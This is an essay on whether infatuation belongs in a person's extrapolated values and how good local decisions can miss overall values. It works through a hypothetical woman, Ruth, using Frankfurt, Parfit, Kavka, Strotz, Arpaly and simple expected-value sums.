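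The earlier Ruth seems the safest starting point because this infatuation has not affected her, though she may have been just as infatuated with her husband when she agreed to marry him. If infatuation disqualifies a starting point, it also casts doubt on her decision to marry. She could answer that she has reaffirmed the marriage many times since, in calmer moods. That is a good answer, but it relies on what she did after the infatuation, not on her having been clear-headed at the start.

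For some people, all three starting points may lead to the same result, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. One reader of Raemon's post, for example, said that a crush seems to hijack their goals, but usually in a way they endorse, because different versions of themselves tend to agree about it. The choice could determine the result for another reader, who tries not to make any decision that limerence could affect, or commits firmly to a plan beforehand, expecting to regret any change.

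Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed a parliament of a person's possible selves. Ruth's could include members from all three periods, but it would need a rule for allocating seats. If she is infatuated for two years of a forty-year adult life and the machine samples all forty years evenly, her infatuated selves get 5% of the seats. If the machine gives more votes to selves who feel more strongly, her infatuated selves could have a much larger share of the vote. Choosing either rule decides part of what the parliament was supposed to settle.

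### The pill and the heroin

Arbital argues that someone deciding whether to take a pill that makes murder seem right would be mistaken to reason that the pill is good because, although they will commit murder, murder will be all right by then.

Arbital explains the error by comparing rightness to a number. A pill can change how many apples you think are on a table without changing how many there are. Similarly, when you ask what is right, the answer is whatever would result from extrapolating your current mind. If a pill changed your desires, you would want to do something other than what is right.

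Ruth could have used this argument a year ago. Suppose she had foreseen that working late with her colleague would make her fall for him and believe she ought to leave her husband. She should not have reasoned that, since leaving would then be right, the late evenings could do no harm. One of Raemon's readers took this worry to an extreme in a comment they later withdrew, asking whether someone's appearance could be dangerous if looking at them would replace the reader's goals with a wish to be with that person.

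However, the infatuated Ruth can also use the pill argument to defend her current values. Another of Raemon's readers, heartbroken over an ex, reported that a dietary supplement cured the heartbreak. If Ruth had a drug that reliably ended infatuation, she would be making the same error as in the murder pill case if she argued that giving up her colleague would be no loss because she would soon stop caring. The argument shows that changing what Ruth wants doesn't settle what is right, but not whether last year's Ruth or the infatuated Ruth is the better starting point.

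Yudkowsky makes a similar point about cravings with his heroin example. A person should judge possible future experiences by their present values, so being able to predict a craving does not in itself give them a reason to satisfy it.

By this standard, last year's Ruth could value experiencing limerence and being loved back, but she should not count the predicted strength of her longing as a reason to satisfy it. Her longing could still count if her earlier values included a wish to act on whatever love she came to feel.

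Limerence resembles a drug in that it arrives without a decision, changes what a person wants, and can seem alien once it has passed. Raemon felt drugged in retrospect, and one reader compared the effects of such emotions to those of a brain injury. Unlike heroin, infatuation comes from within the mind, as part of ordinary human psychology. But Fred's hatred of Steve also came from his own mind, and the extrapolation still removed it.

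Ruth's capacity for infatuation is distinct from her attachment to this colleague. She had the capacity before she met him, so an extrapolation from any of the three starting points has to include it, even if she later rejects it. The attachment is more like the effect of a drug, because it appeared recently and depends on who happened to work near her. But many friendships and marriages also begin by chance, so its origin does not make it worthless. A more useful test is whether she accepts the attachment as her own.

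### Whether Ruth identifies with her longing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right* that merely wanting something does not give a person even a weak reason to pursue it. The desire instead gives them "a problem", because they have to decide what to do about it. They can identify with the desire and give it some place among their priorities, or externalise it and give it none.

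Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. Firing a pistol would satisfy that desire, but he thinks he would have no reason to fire, because he doesn't identify with the desire. He finds it preposterous to say that the desire gives him a weak reason, which stronger reasons outweigh. Even if the desire proved irresistible, he thinks it would have no legitimate authority over him.

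Yudkowsky gives passing desires more weight than Frankfurt does. He says that even a person's whim of the moment counts for something in their extrapolated volition, although their future self's predictable horror may override it. On Frankfurt's view, Ruth's longing could count for nothing, however strong it is. It could also count for something if she accepts it, even if only out of weary resignation.

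Frankfurt sets a higher standard for caring about something, which involves wanting to go on wanting it. A person may want to flick away a crumb and be willing to lose that desire, but if they care about something, they will try to revive the desire when it fades. Ruth could ask herself whether she would feel relief or the loss of something important if she woke up tomorrow without the longing. The people in limerence communities who told Langeslag that they wanted less limerence seem not to care about it in this sense, but perhaps the woman who missed her lover's laugh did.

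In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt used second-order desires to explain freedom of the will. Teaching material from Pomona College summarises his example of an unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. Ruth is in a similar position if she pursues her colleague while wishing that her longing did not move her. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who has no view about which of their desires should move them.

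In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich gives a reason to doubt that Ruth's second-order desire should always win. He describes John, a smoker who would prefer not to want to smoke. John can ask which he prefers, his preference for smoking or his wish to be free of it. He may side with the wish, which would strengthen his resolve to quit. But he may find that he prefers smoking to having that wish, and over time this could weaken the wish.

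Stanovich compares a mind to a boat that its crew must repair at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Any plank could be rotten, including the ones they stand on, and a person's higher-order judgements may come from ideas that harm them. He therefore doesn't treat the highest level as the true self, as he says philosophers tend to do. Ruth's wish to be rid of her longing might express a deep commitment to her husband, or it might come mostly from fear of gossip. Valentine is therefore right that Ruth shouldn't assume her disapproval of the longing is sound, but Ruth has no better reason to assume that the longing itself is sound.

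Frankfurt also gives love an importance that Valentine might welcome, arguing that practical reason gets its authority from love. People don't need a reason to love, but once they love someone, they have a reason to do whatever would benefit that person. For example, children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't come from judging the children exceptionally valuable.

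He bases what is important to people on what they actually care about, but says his account could also include what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. That change would bring his account close to extrapolated volition.

However, Frankfurt warns against confusing love with infatuation or obsession. He defines love as an involuntary concern for the good of a particular person or thing, for its own sake. It need not include a wish to be loved in return. Limerence is also involuntary and fixed on one person, but that wish is central to it. If Ruth would be miserable to learn that her colleague was very happy with somebody else, her longing is not mainly a concern for his good. She may well feel that concern for her husband. If so, Frankfurt's theory puts love above reason and still favours her marriage.

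In *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account*, McKeever objects that leaving out reciprocity overlooks what is distinctively valuable about romantic love, which she thinks comes from the relationship on which the love is based. She defends romance against Frankfurt, but her objection does little to support Ruth's infatuation, because Ruth has that kind of relationship with her husband, not with the person she is infatuated with.

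### Whether irrational love is worth having

McKeever and Saunders make the best case that reflective people might want to keep some of love's irrationality. They call love cognitively irrational when it does not fit the person loved, the relationship, or what the lover believes about them, and strategically irrational when it harms the lover's own interests. Romeo and Juliet barely know each other, love each other far more than this warrants, and die for it, so their love is irrational in both ways. Audiences still tend to see their story as tragic rather than foolish.

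McKeever and Saunders argue that irrationality can improve love by helping people commit to each other and by adding excitement. Lovers may promise to stay together whatever happens. This promise is slightly irrational, because a partner might come to deserve less loyalty, but it is still valuable. Excitement can engage people more fully in something worthwhile, even when it doesn't make them happier.

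McKeever and Saunders also imagine a potion that removes everything irrational from love. Anyone who drank it would love the right person, at the right time and to exactly the right degree. They see advantages in this, but think something important would be missing.

McKeever and Saunders also discuss *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a film in which two former lovers have had their memories of each other erased. The couple meet again, learn how badly their relationship went, and decide to try once more. This comes closer than Romeo and Juliet to an informed choice to let love decide, though McKeever and Saunders point out that people can change, so the second attempt might go better.

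McKeever and Saunders argue that people's endorsement of these parts of love doesn't show that the parts are rational. They can be appropriate because they make love more valuable, and still not fit the person loved. When Elvis sings that he loves someone too much, his love is out of proportion, even if we are glad of it. If they are right, a person's considered values could include an attitude that remains irrational in one ordinary sense.

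McKeever and Saunders's argument does not clearly favour Ruth's colleague. The value of excitement may count for him, but the value of commitment counts for her husband, since part of commitment is staying when someone apparently better comes along. They describe a lecturer who leaves a kind, intelligent husband for a chaotic and selfish student, and say she could be irrational both for loving the student and for not loving her husband.

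### The case for leaving limerence out

People's fondness for *Romeo and Juliet* is weak evidence that they would want such a love for themselves. Few parents who weep at the play would want such a love for their children. At most, their fondness suggests that they want a world that contains infatuation, and perhaps only one that contains stories about it. McKeever and Saunders also accept that some of the admiration may come from a culture that ranks romantic love above friendship and other kinds of care. An extrapolated self that understood this influence might admire infatuation less.

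The potion has a different problem, which is that it removes too much. It takes away obsessive thoughts and the dread of rejection, but also people's generosity about a partner's faults and their willingness to stay through bad years. People may refuse it to keep the generosity. A fairer test of limerence would be a potion that removed only the obsession and the dread and left affection, desire and loyalty intact, which Ruth might gladly take.

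The intensity of Ruth's longing is also a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. If she externalises it, Frankfurt would give it none. Even if she accepts it, her extrapolated self would also care about other people, including her husband, who bears much of the risk and gets none of the excitement. Raemon notes that a relationship might be worth its downsides for the person in love but not for their family, children or colleagues.

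These arguments are strongest against letting infatuation determine a decision, and they give Ruth good reason to limit how much weight she gives it. They are weaker against wanting to experience limerence at all. The surveys of people who want less of it recruited many people it had made miserable, and some who know the harm it can do still want it.

The objections to including limerence in extrapolated values are weakest against the wish for limerence to exist. Yudkowsky's advice about cheesecake, applied to limerence, would favour protecting it without promoting it. But leaving some cheesecakes alone does almost no harm, whereas limerence makes some people wretched for years. A cautious policy could preserve the human capacity for infatuation and still help anyone who wanted to be free of it.

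## How good local decisions can miss a person's overall values

Even if Ruth's considered values give her infatuation some weight, Valentine still has to explain how sensible decisions could keep her from living by those values. Valentine answered that decisions that each look right can together lead to a life that doesn't fit the person's values.

This answer combines two complaints, one about how far ahead people look and one about whether they know what they want. These problems can occur separately, since someone can know exactly what they value but plan only for next week, or carefully plan forty years in pursuit of the wrong thing. It is easier to start with a person who knows what she values and only has to plan for it.

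### Stuck on a low peak

A local decision is a choice judged only by its own expected result. A person judges the same choice globally by comparing whole courses of life and asking which one it would lead to.

Hill climbing, a simple procedure in computer science, shows how local decisions can go wrong. It compares the current position with its neighbours, moves to a better one if there is one, and otherwise stops. Suppose four positions in a row score 4, 6, 2 and 9. Starting at 4, the procedure moves to 6. Both neighbours are now worse, so it stops and never reaches 9. Its measurements were correct and its move was an improvement, but reaching 9 would have required temporarily dropping to 2, which the procedure doesn't allow.

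If the scores had risen steadily from 4 to 9, hill climbing would have reached the top. Valentine's point therefore applies only when a person's life would have to get worse before it could get better. Programmers sometimes move a hill-climbing procedure off a low peak by making it jump to a random point, and an infatuation might do the same for a person. But from a fairly good position, most random jumps lead somewhere worse.

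### Ten years of Ruth's life

Suppose we score each year of Ruth's life by how well it serves her considered values, including her concern for her husband. If she stays with him, each of the next ten years scores 6, for a total of 60. If she leaves him for her colleague, the first two years score only 2 each. The other eight score 9 each if the new life works out and 4 each if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it works out, the expected total for leaving is

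2 × 2 + 8 × [9p + 4(1 − p)] = 36 + 40p.

If Ruth looks one year ahead, she compares 6 with 2 and stays. She makes the same comparison every year, so she never leaves, even if success is certain and leaving is worth 76. Even over four years, a change that is sure to succeed brings 2 + 2 + 9 + 9 = 22, while staying brings 24. Leaving can come out better only if she looks at least five years ahead.

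If she considers all ten years, she should leave when 36 + 40p is more than 60, or when p is above 0.6. In that case, her one-year rule conflicts with her considered values, but planning itself does not. A better plan would correct the mistake without infatuation, just as people often accept two hard years to train for a new career.

Ruth can also plan over the full ten years and still choose wrongly because she misjudges p. If the real chance is 0.7, leaving is worth 64, but a timid Ruth who puts the chance at 0.5 calculates 56, stays, and misses out on 4 points. If the real chance is 0.4, leaving is worth only 52, and an infatuated Ruth who believes the chance is 0.7 will leave and lose 8. Infatuated people tend to overrate the person they love, so overconfidence about the colleague is probably the greater danger, though Ruth may also be too pessimistic about the first two years, like the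 students in the break-up study.

### The value of a way back

The sum changes if Ruth can return to a life that scores 6 when the new one fails. If she finds out after two years, the expected total is

2 × 2 + 8 × [9p + 6(1 − p)] = 52 + 24p,

and leaving is now better whenever p is above one third. Success still gains her 16 points compared with staying, but failure costs her only 8 instead of 24. When the chances are even, the way back is worth 8 points by itself.

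Finding out sooner also helps. If Ruth could tell within a year that the new life had failed, and could then go back, failure would lose her only 4 points, and a one-in-five chance of success would justify the attempt. So before she does anything she can't undo, she should look for a less risky way to learn the same thing. If she suspects she needs more adventure, she could travel or change jobs first. If she suspects her marriage has become dull, she could tell her husband.

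Going back seldom restores everything, as it does in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham might set out and then turn back at the foot of the mountain, but the journey would already have badly damaged the trust between father and son, so turning back is worse than never having set out. Ruth's husband might likewise take her back but never fully trust her again. If her old life then scores 5 a year, the expected total is 44 + 32p and the threshold rises to one half.

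Broome's example also raises a doubt about the scores. He assumes that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that the two aren't equally good. Abraham can then defend both setting out and turning back, but doing both leaves him worse off than if he had stayed at home. Similarly, if Ruth can't put her marriage and her longing on a single scale, she could leave and then return, with a good defence for each decision, and end up with a result she would rank below never having left.

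### Small steps that go too far

In the ten-year example, short-sightedness keeps Ruth where she is, but it can also lead a person into trouble. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he can never permanently go back down. At every setting he prefers to go up one more, but if he always does so, he ends up with ten million dollars and excruciating pain, and he would rather have stayed at 0.

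The manager could get into an affair with her employee in the same way, along the early part of Raemon's curve. She would enjoy each late dinner, and no single dinner would determine whether the affair happened.

The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compare such cases to someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent them from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. They have to stop in time, even though no particular second is the right one to stop at. The manager likewise has to refuse some dinners that would have done no harm. Her overall values require a small local sacrifice, as Valentine's argument allows, but the sacrifice is going home early.

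### Aiming at a guess

So far Ruth and the manager have known what they valued. Valentine's deeper complaint is that people have only a guess.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target. For example, test scores are a fair guide to how well children read until teachers start drilling the children for the test. Valentine claimed to Raemon that the law can reinforce people's biases because they base their choices on thoughts.

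Suppose Ruth believes she wants a calm home above all. In the past her calmer years were also her happier ones, so calm has been a good guide. She now starts choosing things because they are calm. She drops an argumentative friend, turns down a job abroad, and avoids a quarrel that she and her husband badly need to have. Her life gets calmer, but the companionship and trust that used to come with the calm weaken. Planning more skilfully would make this worse, because she would find more ways to trade everything else for calm.

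Even unbiased estimates can lead a person to make a worse choice. If Ruth's estimates of various possible lives are each off by up to two points in either direction, she may rate a life that is really a 6 as an 8 and one that is really a 7 as a 6, and so choose the worse life. The more lives she compares, the more likely she is to have overrated the one she chooses.

Goodhart's law supports Valentine's claim better than the ten-year example does. It explains how Ruth could carefully follow her guess about her values at every step and still end up far from her considered values, and why more calculation might not correct the error. An infatuation that wrecked her calm could lead her to notice what she had been leaving out.

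But longing is a rough guide too, and a person who arranges her whole week around being near somebody has turned nearness into a target. Ruth has probably also overrated how likely the upheaval that tempts her most is to work out. Learning that she wants more than calm wouldn't show that she wants her colleague. When a measure is unreliable, it makes sense to aim at it less hard and to compare it with other measures that are likely to fail in different ways. For instance, Ruth could ask old friends whether she seems well, since she has not been choosing her life to impress them.

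### Dispositions worth having

A person might also make bad decisions because of a trait that is good to have. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers how this could happen if it is rational to do whatever makes one's own life go best. He imagines Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She finds her work rewarding because of this desire, but it also leads her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she worked less, she would be happier and her books would be only slightly worse. But she would work less only if she cared less, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse for her than overworking.

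If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate acts irrationally when she overworks, but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that drives her to. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. In his starker example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does, to stop them identifying the getaway car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational.

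Ruth's capacity for infatuation may resemble Kate's devotion to her books. People who can fall in love may have better lives overall, even if they make some foolish decisions as a result. If so, Valentine is wrong to infer that Ruth's reasoning must be faulty because an infatuation overrides it. Ruth could have soundly decided to keep the capacity, knowing that it would sometimes override her reasoning. The foolish decisions would still be foolish, just as Kate would be better off going to bed on any particular night.

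The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Parfit and held that if a disposition is good for you, it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island. One threatens to explode a bomb whenever he doesn't get his way. The other turns herself into someone who ignores threats, and because he can see this, she remains free. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

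Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to ignore this threat and die. He later added the condition that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life better. Parfit therefore adds to the example that the disposition once saved her life, so its past benefits outweigh its costs, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised rule, it would still be rational for her to die over a coconut, which is very hard to believe. Similarly, Ruth may owe her marriage to her capacity for infatuation, but that gives her no reason to let the same capacity end the marriage.

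### Love as a commitment device

Some dispositions are useful because other people can see them. Parfit describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at night and who promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home. The man cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. The stranger can tell that he would not pay once he was home, and leaves him in the desert. The man would have done better if he were someone who keeps promises even when this is worse for him.

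The American economist Robert Frank thinks love solves a similar problem. *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes his 1988 account, which compares love to a lease. Without a lease, a landlord would evict a tenant as soon as someone offered more rent, and a tenant would leave for anything cheaper, so neither could rely on the other. Couples would have the same difficulty if each person stayed only until someone slightly better came along. In Frank's example, a wife who married for the best available bargain would leave if the actor Tom Selleck moved in next door and announced that he was single, whereas a wife who married for love might well stay.

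In the newspaper column *In the Quest for Love, Costs vs. Benefits*, Frank (2013) argues that emotions often lead people to better relationships than narrow economic calculation would. He adds that costs and benefits still matter, since people reject many otherwise attractive suitors for their poor earning prospects.

If Frank is right, turning down a better partner can be a bad decision locally but still be part of a better life. Valentine's argument depends on a case with this structure, but in Ruth's case, an infatuation that ends her marriage breaks her commitment to her spouse.

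Gelbart and colleagues doubt that love works as Frank describes. They estimated how many potential partners would suit each person less well than their current partner. They reasoned that if love protects couples from temptation, it should stay steady or grow stronger when the alternatives are better. But in samples of 191 and 522 American couples, people with better alternatives reported less love. In a third sample of 166 couples, love declined over a year when a partner came to compare less well with the alternatives. A larger survey also linked better alternatives to weaker love in all 44 countries it covered.

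The researchers suggest that love keeps couples together by discouraging rivals. They asked 253 single people about acts of affection. The more strongly an act showed love for someone else, the less the participants wanted to pursue the person doing it, with a correlation of −0.91 across the acts.

The first three samples consisted mostly of long-established couples, typically together for 13 to 40 years, so they provide little evidence about infatuation. The estimates of alternatives also depend on how people describe their ideal partner, and people in love may describe someone like the partner they have. An earlier experiment cited by Gelbart and colleagues also supports Frank, since people prompted to feel love were better at suppressing thoughts of an attractive alternative. *Pair-Bonding, Romantic Love, and Evolution*, a review, likewise concludes that love suppresses the search for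 other mates. In both accounts, love is useful because it closes off other options, whether in the lover's mind or in the minds of rivals.

### Trials that need commitment

Closing off options seems to conflict with the advice to keep a way back, and a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka helps to explain why. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if it finds one, you will be paid hours before the time for drinking. You keep the money even if you don't drink. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for yourself if you back out.

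The money gives you an excellent reason to intend to drink. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will bring you only a day of illness. Since you have no reason to drink, you can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concludes that reasons for the act limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

A new relationship may succeed only if both people enter it meaning to stay. If Ruth plans to go home at the first sign of trouble, her colleague will probably notice and put less into it. Suppose that full commitment gives the relationship a 70% chance, so that leaving for good is worth 64. A trial with a clean way back is worth as much only if the chance stays at 50% or higher. If her half-heartedness reduces it to 40%, the trial is worth 61.6, which is still better than staying but worse than committing. Reversible trials therefore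 work well for finding out facts, such as whether she misses her husband, but less well for getting anything that depends on commitment.

This is also a problem for anyone who follows Valentine's argument deliberately. If people learn something important by giving themselves up to love, a person who does so only to gain self-knowledge may not learn it.

### Plans and changing preferences

The value of a plan also depends on whether the person will carry it out. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz studied people who abandon their plans only because time has passed. Suppose the manager must choose between an evening with her employee, which she values at 6, and her team's trust, which she values at 10 but would enjoy three days later. She divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Ten days before the evening,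 she puts it at 6/11, or about 0.55, and the trust at 10/14, or about 0.71, so she plans to stay away. When the evening arrives, it is worth 6 to her and the trust only 10/4, or 2.5, so she goes.

She has learned nothing new in those ten days. If each day of waiting had reduced value by the same percentage, her ranking would never have changed, and Strotz showed that in general only this kind of discounting keeps plans stable. A person who foresees a reversal can bind herself beforehand, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. While she is still calm, the manager could move the employee to another team. Or she can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) calls this strategy consistent planning.

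A reversal like the manager's does not support Valentine, because it reveals no value that she had overlooked. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes temptation as a temporary shift in preference, as when someone plans to stream one episode of a programme during a coffee break and then wants another. Resisting seems better by the viewer's own standards. Valentine has a stronger case if Ruth's new preference lasts after the longing fades.

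Edward McClennen argued that people don't need ropes or penalties to keep to a plan. A resolute person adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if they would prefer to do something else when the time comes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and Gauthier think that being rational means deliberating in whatever way best serves one's concerns, which may not mean always choosing the most useful act. Someone who deliberates resolutely can intend to drink Kavka's toxin, so they collect the million and then drink the toxin.

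The main objection is that rationality concerns what a person has reason to do now. By the afternoon, the money is already in the bank and the toxin can only make the drinker ill. Being resolute was useful last night, but that doesn't make drinking the toxin any better today. Parfit's coconut case supports the same objection. McClennen's view is more plausible for the self-torturer, who would do well to choose a stopping point and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, however, think that he only needs to stop in time, with or without a plan.

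Foresight should be enough to get Ruth through the two bad years after leaving, though resoluteness might also help. After the first bad year, going on is worth 34 + 40p, and returning at once to nine years at 6 is worth 54, so she should go on if p is above 0.5. If the chance was good enough for her to leave, it is good enough for her to continue, unless she has learned something discouraging. McClennen's argument also applies to the plan Ruth adopted when she married. An infatuated person who is swept into an affair has nothing to be resolute about, because she has not adopted a plan.

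### Telling a detour from a loss

Valentine's claim that bad local results may be necessary could excuse almost any mistake. Someone who has lost a marriage and a job can say they are still connecting with parts of themselves they don't yet understand. They can credit this process if their life improves, and say it isn't finished if it doesn't. Valentine said only that a mess *might* be needed, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to make one.

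In the ten-year example, Ruth's first two years score 2 whether her new life will succeed or fail, so an unhappy first year is not evidence that she has made a mistake or that she is growing. She needs a sign that is more common in successful changes than in failed ones.

Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of success, and that a sign appears in 80% of successful changes and 40% of failures. If she sees it, her chance of success rises to two thirds, which is enough to justify leaving even without a way back. If she doesn't see it, her chance falls to one quarter, which is too low to justify leaving even with a clean way back after two years. A feeling of certainty would be useless as a sign if infatuated people have it whether the change succeeds or fails.

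If Ruth and her colleague can settle a serious disagreement once the first excitement has worn off, that might be a useful sign. The experience of people who have made similar changes would also help, provided it included those who regretted them. She should also check whether the benefit depends on the upheaval. If she left to escape loneliness and is less lonely a year later because she has made new friends, she could probably have made friends without leaving.

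Her contentment ten years later would be weak evidence, as would a lack of regret, because the change may have altered the values she uses to judge it. Before she leaves, she would do better to write down what she expects to gain, by when, and what would make her turn back.

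## When acting against one's best judgement is rational

Suppose Ruth weighs everything she can think of, concludes that she ought to stop seeing her colleague outside work, and then goes to dinner with him while still believing she shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting against one's best judgement, all things considered, about what one ought to do. Most of them think it is always irrational, but a few think it can be more rational than following the judgement. If they are right, it might be more rational for Ruth to act on her longing to see him than on her conclusion.

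### The enkratic requirement

Ruth is violating the enkratic requirement, which forbids judging that you ought to do something while not intending to do it. *The Enkratic Requirement* (2013) describes it as an uncontroversial requirement of rationality.

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained why breaking the rule seems irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he accepted that someone who acts against their best judgement still acts for a reason. Ruth goes to dinner because she will enjoy it. But she has already counted that enjoyment and decided that other things outweigh it, so by her own standards she has no reason to go to dinner rather than home. Her mistake therefore seems to be incoherence, whatever her colleague turns out to be like.

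Philosophers read the requirement in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, if Ava believes she ought to do this, rationality requires her to intend it. On the wide reading, rationality requires only that she not hold the belief without the intention, so she can also comply by dropping the belief. The wide reading is more plausible, because a terrible conclusion shouldn't create a duty to carry it out. It also allows Ruth to become coherent either by going home or by ceasing to believe that she ought to.

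Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, argues that moving from incoherence to coherence is always rational in one sense, but that in some cases it also matters how a person does it. *The Enkratic Requirement* adds that a person's belief that she ought to do something and her intention to do it should rest on the same considerations. Suppose Ruth persuades herself that she ought to have dinner with a man because they need to discuss a project, but she intends to go because she longs to see him. She is no more rational than before, even though her belief and intention now match.

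### Emily, Sam and Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenged the orthodox view in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). In one of her examples, Emily has always thought she should take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to persevere. Her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. These facts cause her unease, but she never considers them when she deliberates. She eventually quits on an impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. *It just dawned on me that* (2019), a summary of Arpaly's paper, adds that a few years later Emily understands why she was unhappy and can give those facts as her reasons for leaving.

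Another of Arpaly's characters, Sam, wrongly concludes that he should live like a hermit for a few weeks. Suppose he has forgotten how badly he copes without company. If he keeps accepting his friends' invitations, he acts against his conclusion but does what his overlooked reasons support.

The most famous case comes from Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's upbringing has taught him that helping Jim is wrong, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and invents a story about a father with smallpox to keep them away. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia, in which a person acts against their best judgement and does something better than what they judged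 best.

As Alison McIntyre pointed out, Huck considered very little in forming his "best" judgement. He relied mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and ignored his own friendship with Jim.

### How a feeling could be wiser than a conclusion

Arpaly's argument has four main steps:

1. When people deliberate, they consider only some of their reasons.
2. Feelings and habits can respond to reasons that deliberation leaves out.
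3. A person can act for a reason without recognising it as one.
4. How rational an act is depends on how well it fits everything the person believes and wants, and their best judgement is only one of those beliefs.

Suppose Emily's reasons for staying weigh 7 in total and her reasons for leaving weigh 10 (the numbers are invented). If she thinks of all her reasons for staying but only 2 points' worth of her reasons for leaving, she will conclude that she should stay. A feeling that responded to the missing 8 points would push her toward leaving, which her reasons favor overall.

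One objection to the third step is that if Emily doesn't know her reasons, her leaving may just be a lucky accident. Arpaly replies that a tennis player can make a brilliant shot without time to deliberate. She also describes "dawning", in which someone absorbs evidence over a long period and one day realises what to do without having deliberated. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, adds the example of cyclists, who begin a turn by briefly steering the opposite way. Most have no idea that they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it is no accident.

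These examples show that people can act well for reasons they haven't thought about. But nobody in them acts against their own judgement. The tennis player hasn't concluded that she should leave the ball, and when something dawns on a person, their judgement changes too. So the argument depends on the fourth step.

Arpaly defends that step by saying that "An agent's best judgment is just another belief." This defence is inadequate because a best judgement, unlike most beliefs, is supposed to sum up a person's other reasons. A mistake about the capital of Peru would have little bearing on Emily's career, but her conclusion about the doctorate is her attempt to settle what to do. Arpaly could reply that a summary which omits most of the important evidence doesn't deserve much deference.

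### Right acts, rational acts and rational people

Traditionalists can agree that Emily should have left and still fault her for doing so against her best judgement. A student might calculate that the answer to a sum is 41, write down 43 because it feels right, and turn out to be correct. Something has still gone wrong in the student's thinking. If such hunches had been correct a hundred times before, the student should have doubted the calculation.

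Part of this disagreement comes from conflating the claims that the act was right, that it was rational, and that the person was rational.

If the facts supported Emily's leaving, it would have been right even if she had left because of a horoscope. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lois, who eats fish without knowing it contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational.

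On Arpaly's view, Emily's leaving was rational because her unease came from good reasons to leave. If she had left because of the horoscope, her leaving would not have been rational. Inverse akrasia doesn't always involve responding to good reasons, since, as Holton notes, a person can do the right thing against their judgement out of fear, inattention or a tendency to conform.

Whether Emily herself was rational also depends on how well her attitudes fit together and how she dealt with conflicts between them. On the day she left, she thought she was making a mistake, so she was at least partly irrational. Arpaly can accept this, because she claims only that leaving was more rational than staying would have been.

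### Giving up the judgement

Hinchman (2012) argues in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia* that akrasia is always irrational, but that people can reason their way out of it in two ways. They can trust their judgement and form the intention to act on it. Or they can notice that they can't bring themselves to act on it, come to mistrust it, and give it up.

In one of Hinchman's examples, someone decides to invite a new romantic interest away for the weekend, reaches for the phone and pulls back. This may be cowardice, or they may sense that they aren't a good judge of the matter just then. In the second case, Hinchman thinks they can reasonably reopen the question, even though they have found no new reason against calling.

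The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls it wishful thinking to revise a belief about one's reasons to suit an intention. Hinchman replies that Kolodny is discussing a different case, where someone intends to do something they think they have too little reason to do. The person with the phone only fails to intend what they judged best, and ends up undecided. This limits how much Hinchman's argument helps Ruth. If she can't bring herself to stop seeing her colleague, she may reconsider whether she has to, but her reluctance doesn't entitle her to conclude that she ought to go to dinner.

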